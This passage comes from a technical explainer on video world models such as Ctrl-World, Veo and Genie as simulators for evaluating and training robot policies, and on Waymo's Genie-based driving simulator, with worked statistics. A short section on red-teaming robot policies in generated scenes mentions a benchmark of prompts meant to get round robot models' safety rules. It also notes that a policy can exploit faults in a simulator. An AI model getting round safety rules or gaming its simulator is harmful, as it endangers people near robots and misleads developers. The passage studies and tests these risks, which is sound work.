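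On the real robot, the success rate rose from 30 to 75 per cent. With practice on the whole task and the same rewards for each stage, it reached 55 per cent. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the improvement over the original policy is convincing, but the four extra successes compared with whole-task practice could be luck.

In a broader test, Zhou and colleagues trained a single policy on six shorter tasks. They used 120 real trials of each task to build the simulator and collected no more real trials after that. Success rose on every task, and the average went from 39.2 to 55.8 per cent. *RISE* (2026) also reports gains on real robots, of 35 points or more over earlier methods on three tasks.

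### Why successful video produces false successes

People usually record robot demonstrations so that a policy can imitate them, and they leave out clumsy attempts. In these recordings, when a gripper closes near a cup, the cup almost always rises. A world model can predict the rise from the picture alone, without learning that the cup stays on the table if the fingers close two centimetres too far to the left.

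Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, express this problem mathematically. Let x be the situation, a the action and f(x, a) a model's prediction of whether the action will succeed. Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation, so that a = π(x). Another model,

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

ignores the action it receives, yet makes exactly the same predictions on the training data. The data therefore gives no reason to prefer the model that pays attention to actions. This doesn't prove that a trained network will ignore them, but it shows why more demonstrations of the same kind may not help.

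In the VLAW experiment, Guo and colleagues measured the effect by replaying recorded commands in two versions of Ctrl-World and comparing the outcomes in 50 clips. One version had trained further on expert demonstrations alone, and the other had also trained on the policy's own attempts.

| Real outcome | Generated success, experts only | Generated success, experts and policy attempts |
|---|---|---|
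| 30 successes | 28 | 26 |
| 20 failures | 11 | 1 |

Both versions were first trained on DROID, which includes 19,000 failures, but further training on successes in a new setting still produced the bias. World models do not always overestimate success, however. With only its DROID training, Ctrl-World underestimated success in all 21 of the earlier comparisons.

These error rates have a large effect on the selected trials. Suppose that a policy would succeed in 20 of 100 real attempts. The version trained further on experts alone would show about 19 of those successes, but also 44 false ones, so only 30 per cent of the apparent successes would work on the real arm. The other version would show about 17 real successes and 4 false ones, so 81 per cent would be real. This calculation already assumes a perfect judge, so a better judge can't correct these errors, which are in the video itself.

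The error is largest for weak policies, because they have more failures for the model to turn into successes. In simulated tests in *DreamTrue* (2026), the success rate in a baseline model's generated trials was roughly 0.087 plus 0.919 times the true rate. A policy that never succeeded would therefore appear to succeed in about 9 per cent of trials, while one that always succeeded would get about the right score.

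Describing a failure in the instruction does not necessarily overcome the bias. In one case in *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean lift.

### Which failures to record

The simplest remedy is to record the policy's attempts, as in VLAW, because they contain its own mistakes. A robot can also collect varied data without much supervision. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had one model propose tasks from the camera image while a policy attempted them, for up to eight hours at a time. Compared with training on six hours of human demonstrations, training on six hours of this play reduced the world model's visual error by about 18 per cent for missed grasps, but by only 2 per cent for successful actions.

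Xu and colleagues produced failures deliberately. They took a successful demonstration, left the beginning unchanged, and altered later commands so that, for example, the gripper closed too weakly or opened too early. They then replayed the commands on a real arm and recorded the result. The original and altered recordings start the same way but can end differently, so the model has to use the commands to predict the outcome.

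They tested this on a version of Ctrl-World adapted to a cup task. After training on successes alone, it generated endings that an automatic comparison with recorded images judged closer to success than failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. Adding altered replays to the training reduced this to 10 of 30. Human raters also checked predictions for 15 failures. They saw success in eight predictions from a model adapted on successes and in none from the model also trained on altered replays.

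A less optimistic model is not necessarily better. On one set of simulated tasks, a model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99 per cent of successes. A useful model must distinguish successes from failures, which requires examples of both for similar actions. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) identifies failures that come close to success as a particular weakness of video world models, so these are especially worth recording.

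Better data should also produce better policies. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four real tasks, using a procedure based on VLAW with two world models. One was Ctrl-World trained on expert demonstrations. The other, WorldSync, also learned from simulated trials with a much wider range of actions, including unsuccessful ones. The table gives success rates over 25 real trials.

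| Task | Before | Practice in expert-trained Ctrl-World | Practice in WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Putting pens in a holder | 72% | 64% | 88% |

On average, Ctrl-World raised success by two points and WorldSync by 19. WorldSync also had training objectives that tied the video more closely to the commands, so the wider data may not account for the whole difference. But when Chen and colleagues trained six existing world models on wider data in simulation, all six followed commands more accurately.

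### What Genie 4 would need

Genie 4 can already start a scene from a picture of a table, which is one part of this cycle, but it still lacks an input for joint commands. Google could probably add one, as the Ctrl-World team did with Stable Video Diffusion, but outside researchers cannot do so through Google's hosted service. Captions cannot replace joint commands, because their wording may determine whether the grasp succeeds.

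Genie 4 would also have to generate the views from the robot's cameras together. Three separate sessions could show the cup in the gripper in one view and on the table in another. The wrist view is particularly different from Genie 4's usual output, because the camera moves with the arm and the gripper's fingers fill much of the picture.

Ctrl-World generates one second of video and then waits for the policy's next commands, while Genie 4 cannot pause for a slow policy.

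The recordings for this training should come from the robot that will do the work, and they should include its failures. The VLAW team used 50 real attempts per type of task in each round, and Zhou and colleagues used 120 per task. Genie 4's general training cannot replace these recordings, because online video contains plenty of dropped cups but rarely shows a robot's gripper missing one by a centimetre.

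Price would be a smaller obstacle than it is for training from scratch. At Genie 4's public rate, 400 generated trials of 20 seconds each would cost about $800 per task for a single camera view. Genie 4 might also give the policy more varied practice than current robot world models can. Sharma and colleagues found that their world model could not handle starting images far from its training data, and Genie 4 can generate a much wider range of scenes.

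Google DeepMind has already adapted another of its video generators, Veo, to follow a robot's movements, and used it to test policies.

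## Gemini Robotics policies tested in a Veo simulator

Google DeepMind has tested robot policies in video generated by its Veo model rather than Genie. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes how the team adapted Veo to follow the movements of a two-armed robot and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The adapted model ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. The team did not use the generated trials for training.

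### Turning Veo into a robot simulator

The team started with Veo 2, which turns random noise into video in steps, much as Dreamer 4's world model does. Because Veo 2 normally follows a written description rather than a robot's movements, the team trained it further on recordings of robots doing many tasks in many settings. The adapted model takes a current camera image and a sequence of robot poses and predicts the video frames as the robot moves through those poses.

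The robot has four cameras, one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The team tiled the four images into a single picture and trained Veo to generate all four views together, which helps keep them consistent.

Each test starts with a written instruction and a real image from each camera. The policy plans one second of movement at a time, as 50 commands. Veo generates video of the resulting movement, and the policy uses the generated images to plan the next second. After eight seconds of video, a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

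### Eight policies and 80 scenes

The robot was an ALOHA 2, which has two arms mounted at a table. The policies were eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action policy small enough to run on a single graphics chip. It had learned from 12 months of recordings of people operating ALOHA 2 robots remotely.

The team chose five tasks, such as putting grapes in one compartment of a box, or passing a banana from one hand to the other and putting it in a bowl. It varied the positions of the objects, the clutter on the table and the backdrop. It also varied the instructions by rephrasing them, making them more or less specific, translating them into Spanish, or adding typing errors, as in "put the brwn bar into the top pckt of the lnch bag". The team tested eight policies on each of the resulting 80 combinations of scene and instruction, which gave 640 pairs of real and generated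 attempts to compare.

Veo ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but rose roughly linearly with them. The conditions favoured Veo, because the scenes resembled the recordings used to train both it and the policies. The real ranking is slightly uncertain, since a success rate measured over 80 trials can easily be off by ten points.

### Two measures of agreement

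The team measured agreement in two ways. *Pearson correlation* shows how closely the real and predicted success rates follow a straight line. If x is a policy's real success rate and y its predicted one, with averages x̄ and ȳ, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The result is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever its slope, so a simulator that halves every success rate still scores 1.

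The other measure is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced with SIMPLER. In symbols, for n policies with real success rates R,

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator misorders i and j, otherwise 0]

A score of 0 means the simulator ranked every pair correctly. The invented example below shows how the two measures differ.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Predicted success after changing B |
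|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.075 |

In the first set of predictions, every score is 15 to 25 points too low, but the order is right, so a developer would correctly choose A. Raising B's score to 60 per cent makes it more accurate, but the developer would then choose B, whose real success rate is 15 points lower than A's. The correlation is still high, at 0.90. The MMRV is 0.075, the average of 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and zero for the other two.

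*PrimeSim* (2026) found something similar when it compared two world models using eight policies, with a conventional simulator called LIBERO as the reference instead of a real robot. One model's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO's, but it underrated the strongest policies. Three policies that succeeded in 79, 82 and 85 per cent of attempts in LIBERO scored 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 per cent in that model, so the best of the three came last, by one attempt out of 300. The paper's own model, also called PrimeSim, ranked all eight policies correctly and was off by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

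Correlation also depends on which policies are compared. Success rates in the PrimeSim test ranged from 29 to 85 per cent, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Comparing two recent versions of the same policy is harder. Li and colleagues point out that when policies perform almost equally well, random variation in the real trials can change the correlation drastically.

A simulator that evaluates one group of policies accurately may not do so for the next policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a fault in the generated video. The risk is greatest for a policy trained in the same simulator.

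Success rates also don't show how a policy fails. Two policies may each succeed 60 per cent of the time, but one may fail by missing the cup and the other by knocking it off the table. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore includes a policy's risk profile among the properties a simulator should preserve.

### Cloths, soft toys and a pink brush

The Gemini Robotics Team also tested scenes that differed from the training recordings. It took a real image from the overhead camera and used Nano Banana, Google's image editor, to edit it from a written description. A second adapted version of Veo 2 then generated matching images for the other three cameras. When the edit added a new object for the robot to handle, the team changed the instruction to match.

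There were four kinds of edit:

- a red, green or blue cloth as a new background
- a small soft toy, 8 to 10 centimetres in size, as a distraction
- a larger soft toy, 25 to 30 centimetres in size
- an unfamiliar object to handle, such as a teacup, a toy elephant or a pink kitchen brush.

To check the predictions, the team rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as it could and ran five of the policies there.

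For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that the soft toys would reduce performance the least, a new background would reduce it more, and an unfamiliar object would reduce it the most. The results of the real trials largely matched these predictions, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. These figures compare kinds of scene for one policy rather than different policies. The correlation is weak evidence by itself because it covers so few conditions. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7 per cent of the time.

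The generated videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put the pink brush in the bowl, the policy reached for a banana. Many of its failures with unfamiliar objects were of this kind. To fix them, the developer needs to improve how the policy connects words with objects, perhaps by recording more examples with new objects, because more practice at gripping would not help.

Veo's predictions also followed the real differences between the five policies, especially for new backgrounds and soft toys. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them hard to tell apart.

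Editing a picture is much quicker than building the same scene in a physics engine, but Veo can only estimate how heavy or slippery the brush is. The test therefore shows more reliably whether a policy recognises the brush than whether it can keep its grip.

### A hand beside the red block

Generated scenes are particularly useful for safety tests, because a real test of whether a robot will hit someone's hand could injure that person. The team used this method for *red teaming*, deliberately searching for situations where a system behaves dangerously.

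The team generated tabletop images and matching requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered them. Each scene had to contain a hazard, such as a knife or a full glass, and the danger had to depend on both the image and the request. The request also had to make a mistake possible. For example, "pick up the bottle" is ambiguous when there are several bottles and one is unsafe to handle.

The team left out requests that are dangerous however the robot carries them out, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device. A filter can reject those before the robot moves. In the remaining scenes, the team could find out whether the policy was safe only by letting it act.

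In one generated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" when a person's hand was near the block. It reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team then set up both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

These replications show that the search can find real dangers, but not how many it misses or how many of its warnings are false. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) therefore classes the safety findings as qualitative, unlike the numerical results for ranking. To measure how reliable the warnings are, the team could stage a random sample of the generated accidents with props and count how many happen again. It would also need to stage a sample of scenes that looked safe.

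Even with a perfect simulator, a policy that had no accidents in 300 generated attempts could still have a true accident rate as high as 1 per cent. Veo is also a poor guide to how severe an accident would be, because it generates no forces.

DeepMind's later safety benchmarks focus on the models that direct a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether such a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November, tests resistance to prompts meant to get round safety rules. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*. A model could do well on both benchmarks and still direct a policy that brushes against someone's hand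 while reaching for a block, so developers also need to test the robot's movements.

### Objects that appear from nowhere

Veo is least reliable when the robot touches objects, especially small ones. In one simulated attempt, a new object appeared on the table while the gripper was handling another. The Gemini Robotics Team expects more varied recordings of contact to reduce such errors.

Faults like this probably account for some of Veo's low success rates, since a policy can't complete its task if the object changes or vanishes. They do little harm to the ranking if they affect all policies equally. But if Veo handles fingertip contact badly, a policy that picks up a grape gently with the gripper's fingertips could score lower than one that scoops it up with the side of the gripper, even if the fingertip policy is better on the real robot.

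Other world models err in the opposite direction. *BridgeV2W* (2026) reports that its model tends to overestimate success, as Ctrl-World did after further training on expert demonstrations alone. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier than they really were, although that comparison used only five real trials for each combination of task and policy. In *DreamTrue*, which tested its model on attempts in a conventional simulator, training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost eliminated the overall bias.

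Veo's simulated attempts last eight seconds, which is long enough to put a banana in a bowl but not to pack a whole lunch bag. The team says generating consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more is an unsolved problem. It also wants faster generation and automatic scoring, since a person had to judge every generated attempt in the study.

Many later studies use automatic judges, which can introduce errors. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its judge against human labels on 48 real robot attempts, half of them successful. The check is sensible but small. Real video also lacks the objects that appear from nowhere in generated video, so the judge may do worse on the generated videos it has to score.

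### What 50 real trials can tell a developer

Real trials avoid these errors, but a developer needs a lot of them. If a policy succeeds in a share p of n trials, the 95 per cent interval around that result extends in each direction by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 trials and a success rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 46 and 74 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

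Comparing two policies is even harder, because both results are uncertain. If their true success rates are 60 and 70 per cent, a developer needs about 350 trials of each policy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At two minutes a trial, including the time to put the objects back, one comparison on one task takes about 23 hours.

Policies can become harder to compare as they improve. EconoTimes reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind's newest policy, succeeded 96 per cent of the time at picking and packing parts in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz. Distinguishing a policy with a 96 per cent success rate from one with a 98 per cent rate takes more than 1,100 trials of each. A simulator could run those trials at low cost, but it would have to reproduce rare failures accurately.

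### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A developer can combine many simulated trials with a small number of real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called SureSim. The policy attempts the same task from the same starting scene on the real robot and in the simulator, and this is repeated to produce a set of paired trials. SureSim then uses the average difference within the pairs to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated trials.

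In a simple version, Y is a real result and f a simulated one, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. With n pairs and N further simulated trials, the estimate is

average of f over the N simulated trials + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 41 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the real robot and 40 per cent of the time in the simulator. Adding this 20-point difference to the 41 per cent gives an estimated real success rate of 61 per cent.

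Whether this is more precise than the 50 real trials alone depends on how often the two results in a pair agree. The table shows the approximate 95 per cent margin of error for a policy whose true success rates are 60 per cent in reality and 40 per cent in the simulator.

| Trials | Share of pairs that agree | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials only | | 13.6 points |
| 50 pairs and 1,000 simulated trials | 80% | 11.5 points |
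| 50 pairs and 1,000 simulated trials | 74% | 13.4 points |
| 50 pairs and 1,000 simulated trials | 48%, no relation between results | 19.4 points |

A simulator with a 20-point bias can agree with real trials at most 80 per cent of the time, and at that level every simulated success is also a real one. Without the simulator, the same margin would take about 70 real trials, so the simulator saves about 20. More simulated trials would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 11 points.

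If the simulated results are unrelated to the real ones, the correction adds random variation and the developer would do better to ignore the simulator. The correction helps only when the differences between paired simulated and real results vary less than the real results do.

Badithela and colleagues found a similar pattern with a real Panda arm and a physics engine. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for attempts that got as far as a grasp. They tested one policy, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, on the other objects. The average correlation between its real and simulated scores for the same object was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, SureSim narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 points and reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 per cent.

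They also tested π0, a more general policy they had trained further on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20 per cent. Without the hardest position, the policy did well on most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved nothing.

To get even this much agreement, the researchers simulated each attempt from 20 positions within a two-centimetre square and averaged the results, because a grasp that works from one position may fail from another a centimetre away. They also used the same random seed in reality and in simulation, which is the number that determines the policy's random choices.

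Video simulators may not yet agree with individual trials often enough for the method to help much. *WorldLine* (2026) compared five simulators on recorded commands from two robot datasets. An automatic judge decided whether each generated attempt had succeeded, and its verdicts matched the real outcomes 71 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the simulator. For the policy in the table, 74 per cent agreement reduces the margin by only 0.2 points. Some of the errors could be the judge's, so a better judge might help.

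A simulator can be unreliable about individual attempts and still rank policies well, because many of its errors cancel when a developer averages over hundreds of attempts. Veo is therefore more useful for choosing two or three promising policies from a large group than for estimating how often the best one will succeed. To measure that success rate, the developer needs real trials of the chosen policy. Paired simulated and real trials of an earlier policy can't replace them, because the simulator's bias may differ between policies.

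### Newer simulators and newer robots

Several world models published in 2026 predict very well how policies rank on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in generated video, using the same starting images as RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot tests. Its results had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's. The simulated trials took 100 hours in total on an Nvidia H100 chip, and the correlation improved as the number of trials rose.

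*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies from RoboArena, each tested in 90 sessions. But its world model received the full sequence of commands for each session in advance, so the policies never responded to the generated images. *OSCAR* (2026) also replayed commands. This is an easier test than RoboWorld's, because in a closed loop a cup drawn two centimetres out of place can cause the policy to reach for the wrong spot, and its later commands will then differ from those in the real trial. Replaying also saves little work for a new policy, because a developer must first run it on the real robot to record its commands.

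Not all world models score highly. *BWM* (2026) compares six of them with a conventional simulator on the same five policies. The correlations ranged from 0.483 for a version of Nvidia's Cosmos to 0.986 for Ctrl-World. Veo's success is therefore weak evidence about Genie 4, even though the same company made both.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a similar test of its newer policies in either Veo or Genie. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a whole humanoid robot, and Parada describes it walking to a table, picking up a watering can and carrying it to a shelf. It can also tie knots and seal plastic bags with a five-fingered hand. A simulator for these tasks would have to follow the robot around a room for much longer than eight seconds and be much better at showing contact between fingers and small or flexible objects. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced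 a further improvement in dexterity and reliability in November.

Outside researchers have tested Genie 3, but only as a place to move around. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) used a program, not a robot policy, to press keys in Genie 3's web page and test how stable its worlds remained over time.

To test robots in Genie 4, DeepMind would have to adapt it to robot movements and several cameras, as it did with Veo. Waymo, which has the same parent company, has already adapted Genie 3 similarly for its self-driving cars.

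## Waymo's driving simulator built on Genie 3

The Waymo World Model is a driving simulator made by Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo announced the simulator, an adaptation of Genie 3, in *The Waymo World Model* (February 2026). The simulator shows that engineers with access to a Genie model can give it a real machine's controls and sensors. Genie 4 still lacks these for robots. Waymo has shown many videos from the simulator but does not appear to have published any measure of how closely it matches real driving.

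### Driving commands in, camera and lidar out

The Waymo Driver, the company's driving software, combines data from cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections. If a pulse returns after a time t, the object is at a distance

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. A pulse that returns after 0.2 microseconds has therefore hit something 30 metres away. Many such measurements together form a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings.

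Genie 3 generates only pictures, so Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data in the same form as its sensors do. Waymo has not explained how the network does this. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes one possible design, a driving world model with two billion parameters that generates seven matching camera views and has an additional branch to generate the lidar data.

One of Waymo's demonstrations shows an encounter with an elephant, which visitors to its website can view as a point cloud. A three-metre elephant 30 metres away looks as large in a picture as a 1.5-metre calf at 15 metres. Real lidar measures the distance by timing the reflection, but the simulator has no reflection to time, so it has to infer the distance from the scene. It can learn to do this for cars from the fleet's many recordings, but those recordings probably include few or no elephants. The generated picture and point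 cloud could therefore match each other and still both put the elephant at the wrong distance.

Engineers can control the simulator by specifying the car's driving actions, by setting the layout of the scene (including roads, traffic lights and other road users), or by describing the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in text. This combines the action conditioning that a robot needs with the text steering in Genie 4. An engineer can type a request for snow and leave the driving to the Waymo Driver, so the Driver's own actions determine whether it copes.

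### Leaving the recorded route

Other simulators reconstruct a street from a recorded drive. One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as many small, coloured blobs that a program can draw from new viewpoints. According to Waymo, the picture breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the recording doesn't show what the car would see there. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which introduces a competing world model, makes a similar criticism of reconstruction.

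The Waymo World Model fills in the missing views, so engineers can use a past drive in which the car yielded to test whether it could safely have been more assertive.

The disadvantage is that invented parts of the scene look as real as recorded ones. If the car originally waited behind a parked van, its cameras may never have recorded the pavement on the other side. When the simulated car pulls out, the model has to invent that pavement, which will probably be empty because most pavements in the training video are. But the real car may have waited because a child could have been standing there.

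### A car coming the wrong way

Waymo's announcement opens with a simulation in which the Driver avoids a vehicle going the wrong way. The simulation begins as a replay of a real event, then switches to camera and lidar data from a faster version of the world model.

From that point, the test has to run in a closed loop. The Driver receives the generated sensor data and plans a path, then the simulator moves the car and generates what its sensors would detect next. On Waymo's real cars, a separate safety system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

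Waymo also has an AI system called the Critic, which checks for bad driving in simulation and on the road, based on safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Waymo has not published a standard for passing the wrong-way test, but a simple one would require the car to move out of the other vehicle's path without hitting anything or leaving the road.

Suppose the Waymo car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and has to move 3.5 metres sideways, about the width of a lane. If it accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared for half the distance and slows at the same rate for the other half, the move takes 2√(3.5/3), or about 2.2 seconds. Adding half a second to detect the danger and plan brings the total to about 2.7 seconds. The table shows how much time the car has before the vehicles meet, depending on the other vehicle's speed and how far away it is when it first becomes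 recognisable.

| Speed of wrong-way vehicle | Recognisable at 80 m | At 110 m | At 160 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3.2 s | 4.4 s | 6.4 s |
| 20 m/s | 2.3 s | 3.1 s | 4.6 s |
| 30 m/s | 1.8 s | 2.4 s | 3.6 s |

In three of the nine cases, the car has too little time and would need to swerve harder or brake, so a fair test would not mark it down for an uncomfortable ride.

The result also depends on how well the model draws distant objects. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a car 110 metres away is about 18 pixels across. If blur delays recognition of a wrong-way vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second until it is 80 metres away, a swerve that would have avoided it no longer does. If the model draws distant cars more clearly than a real camera would show them, the test is too easy.

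### Videos instead of measurements

Waymo's other examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. They show that the model can generate a wide range of scenes with both camera and lidar data. Because Waymo chose the examples, they don't show how often the model fails. They also don't show whether the Driver behaves in these simulated scenes as it would on a real road.

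Some other developers publish scores for realism. A common one is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. The FID then compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of these numbers for real (r) and generated (g) pictures:

FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score means the two sets of pictures are more alike. The Fréchet video distance (FVD) does the same for video clips. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) reports an FID of 7.04 and an FVD of 64.97 on a public set of driving recordings. The closest comparable model, Epona, had an FVD of 82.8.

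Waymo could not tell from these scores whether its simulator responds correctly to the car. Both scores would stay the same if a developer shuffled the generated clips so that each one was paired with the wrong steering commands.

A more useful test would start the simulator at many points in real drives and compare how often the Driver brakes hard in simulation and on the road. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so an event that happens once in ten million miles should have occurred about 20 times. Twenty events are enough for a rough comparison, but Waymo probably has no real elephant encounter to compare with the generated one.

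Waymo also has not shown how much the generated scenes improve the Driver. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) treats the value of photorealistic video for driving decisions as an open question across the field. Waymo's total of tens of billions of simulated miles doesn't help answer it, because the company has not said how many of those miles came from the World Model rather than its other simulators. It had already driven billions of simulated miles when it introduced the model.

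### Why driving is easier to simulate than a grasp

A generated world is better suited to driving than to handling objects, partly because engineers can calculate a car's movement without the world model. A standard approximation, the bicycle model, treats each pair of wheels as one:

ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = (v/L) tan δ

Here x and y are the car's position, θ is its heading, v its speed, L the distance between the front and rear wheels, and δ the steering angle. If L is three metres, v is ten metres per second and δ is five degrees, the car turns about 17 degrees each second. The world model then only has to generate the view from the new position. But when a gripper closes on a cup, the cup's movement depends on contact forces that the world model has to estimate from pictures.

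A driving test can also stop as soon as the car hits something, because the Driver has already failed. The simulator therefore doesn't need to model the damage correctly. A robot has to touch a cup to pick it up, so its simulator must model the contact correctly.

The important exception is the contact between the tyres and the road. The shortest braking distance is about v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient. At 15 metres per second, that is 16 metres on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7) and 57 metres on snow (μ = 0.2). One of Waymo's scenes shows snow on a tropical street. Unless the simulator also lowers the friction, the car will brake there as if the road were dry. Waymo has not explained how it handles this.

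### Other drivers and missing radar

Waymo wants the surrounding traffic to respond naturally when the Driver brakes or swerves, but other people's reactions are much harder to predict than the car's own movement. Engineers can specify how other road users behave in the World Model, but a fixed script can't respond when the Driver does something unexpected. If the model generates the response instead, the accuracy of that response depends on the training video.

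This matters for Waymo's question about whether a car could have driven more assertively. Suppose that real drivers give way to a merging car 70 per cent of the time, but generated drivers do so 95 per cent of the time. The simulator would then show a conflict in 5 per cent of merges instead of 30 per cent, and a Driver trained there would learn to push in. Recorded driving makes this error more likely because it contains few unsafe manoeuvres.

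Nvidia's OmniDreams uses a separate traffic simulator alongside the world model, so developers can check the other cars' behaviour against traffic data instead of judging it from pictures, although the traffic simulator can also be wrong. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes the system running in a closed loop with a real driving policy.

Sensor faults are another difficulty. Rain and fog scatter laser pulses, and dirt can cover a camera, so a generated storm should degrade the sensor data as well as darken the sky. Waymo values radar because it can measure speed and detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust. But in February, Waymo listed only camera and lidar data as outputs of the World Model. Unless another simulator supplied radar data, a test in a generated storm would leave out the sensor that is most useful in those conditions.

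### Closed ramps and flooded streets

A simulator can estimate how often the Driver fails in a given situation, but not how often that situation occurs on real roads. The total failure rate per mile is

R = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

where f is how often each situation occurs per mile and p is the chance that the Driver fails when it does.

In a hypothetical example, a car meets a wrong-way vehicle once in five million miles and fails 10 per cent of the time, which causes one failure every 50 million miles. It meets a closed motorway ramp once in 50,000 miles and fails 0.5 per cent of the time, which causes one failure every 10 million miles. A test with equal numbers of both would make the wrong-way vehicle look like the bigger problem, although the closed ramp causes five times as many failures. Fixing the ramp problem first would prevent more harm unless wrong-way crashes were more than five times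 as severe.

Waymo's recent problems have involved fairly ordinary hazards. In June 2026, it recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways because of such incidents, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Waymo called the restriction temporary (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026).

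*世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (Vincent, 2026), a column for the Chinese site DoNews, notes that Waymo had also recalled about 3,800 cars in May because some failed to avoid standing water. Three months earlier, Waymo had shown a flooded street generated by the World Model. Generating a flood therefore does not guarantee that the Driver can handle one, though Waymo has not disclosed whether it used that scene for training or testing.

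Vincent does not treat the recalls as proof that world models are defective. A car may enter a construction zone because it fails to recognise the closure or because it prioritises avoiding something else, and those faults need different tests. He argues that turning real failures into new training and test scenes matters more than generating ever more rare events. The World Model should help with this because it can start from a recorded drive and vary the signs, traffic or light. But the work-zone incidents show that Waymo's testing as a whole missed or underestimated an important problem.

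### Street View in Project Genie

Genie worlds outside Waymo can also start from real places. On 19 May, Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026) announced in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* that users could choose a place in the United States and start a world from Google's Street View photographs of it. They suggested that AI agents and robots could practise in such worlds. Street View has 280 billion images, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model*.

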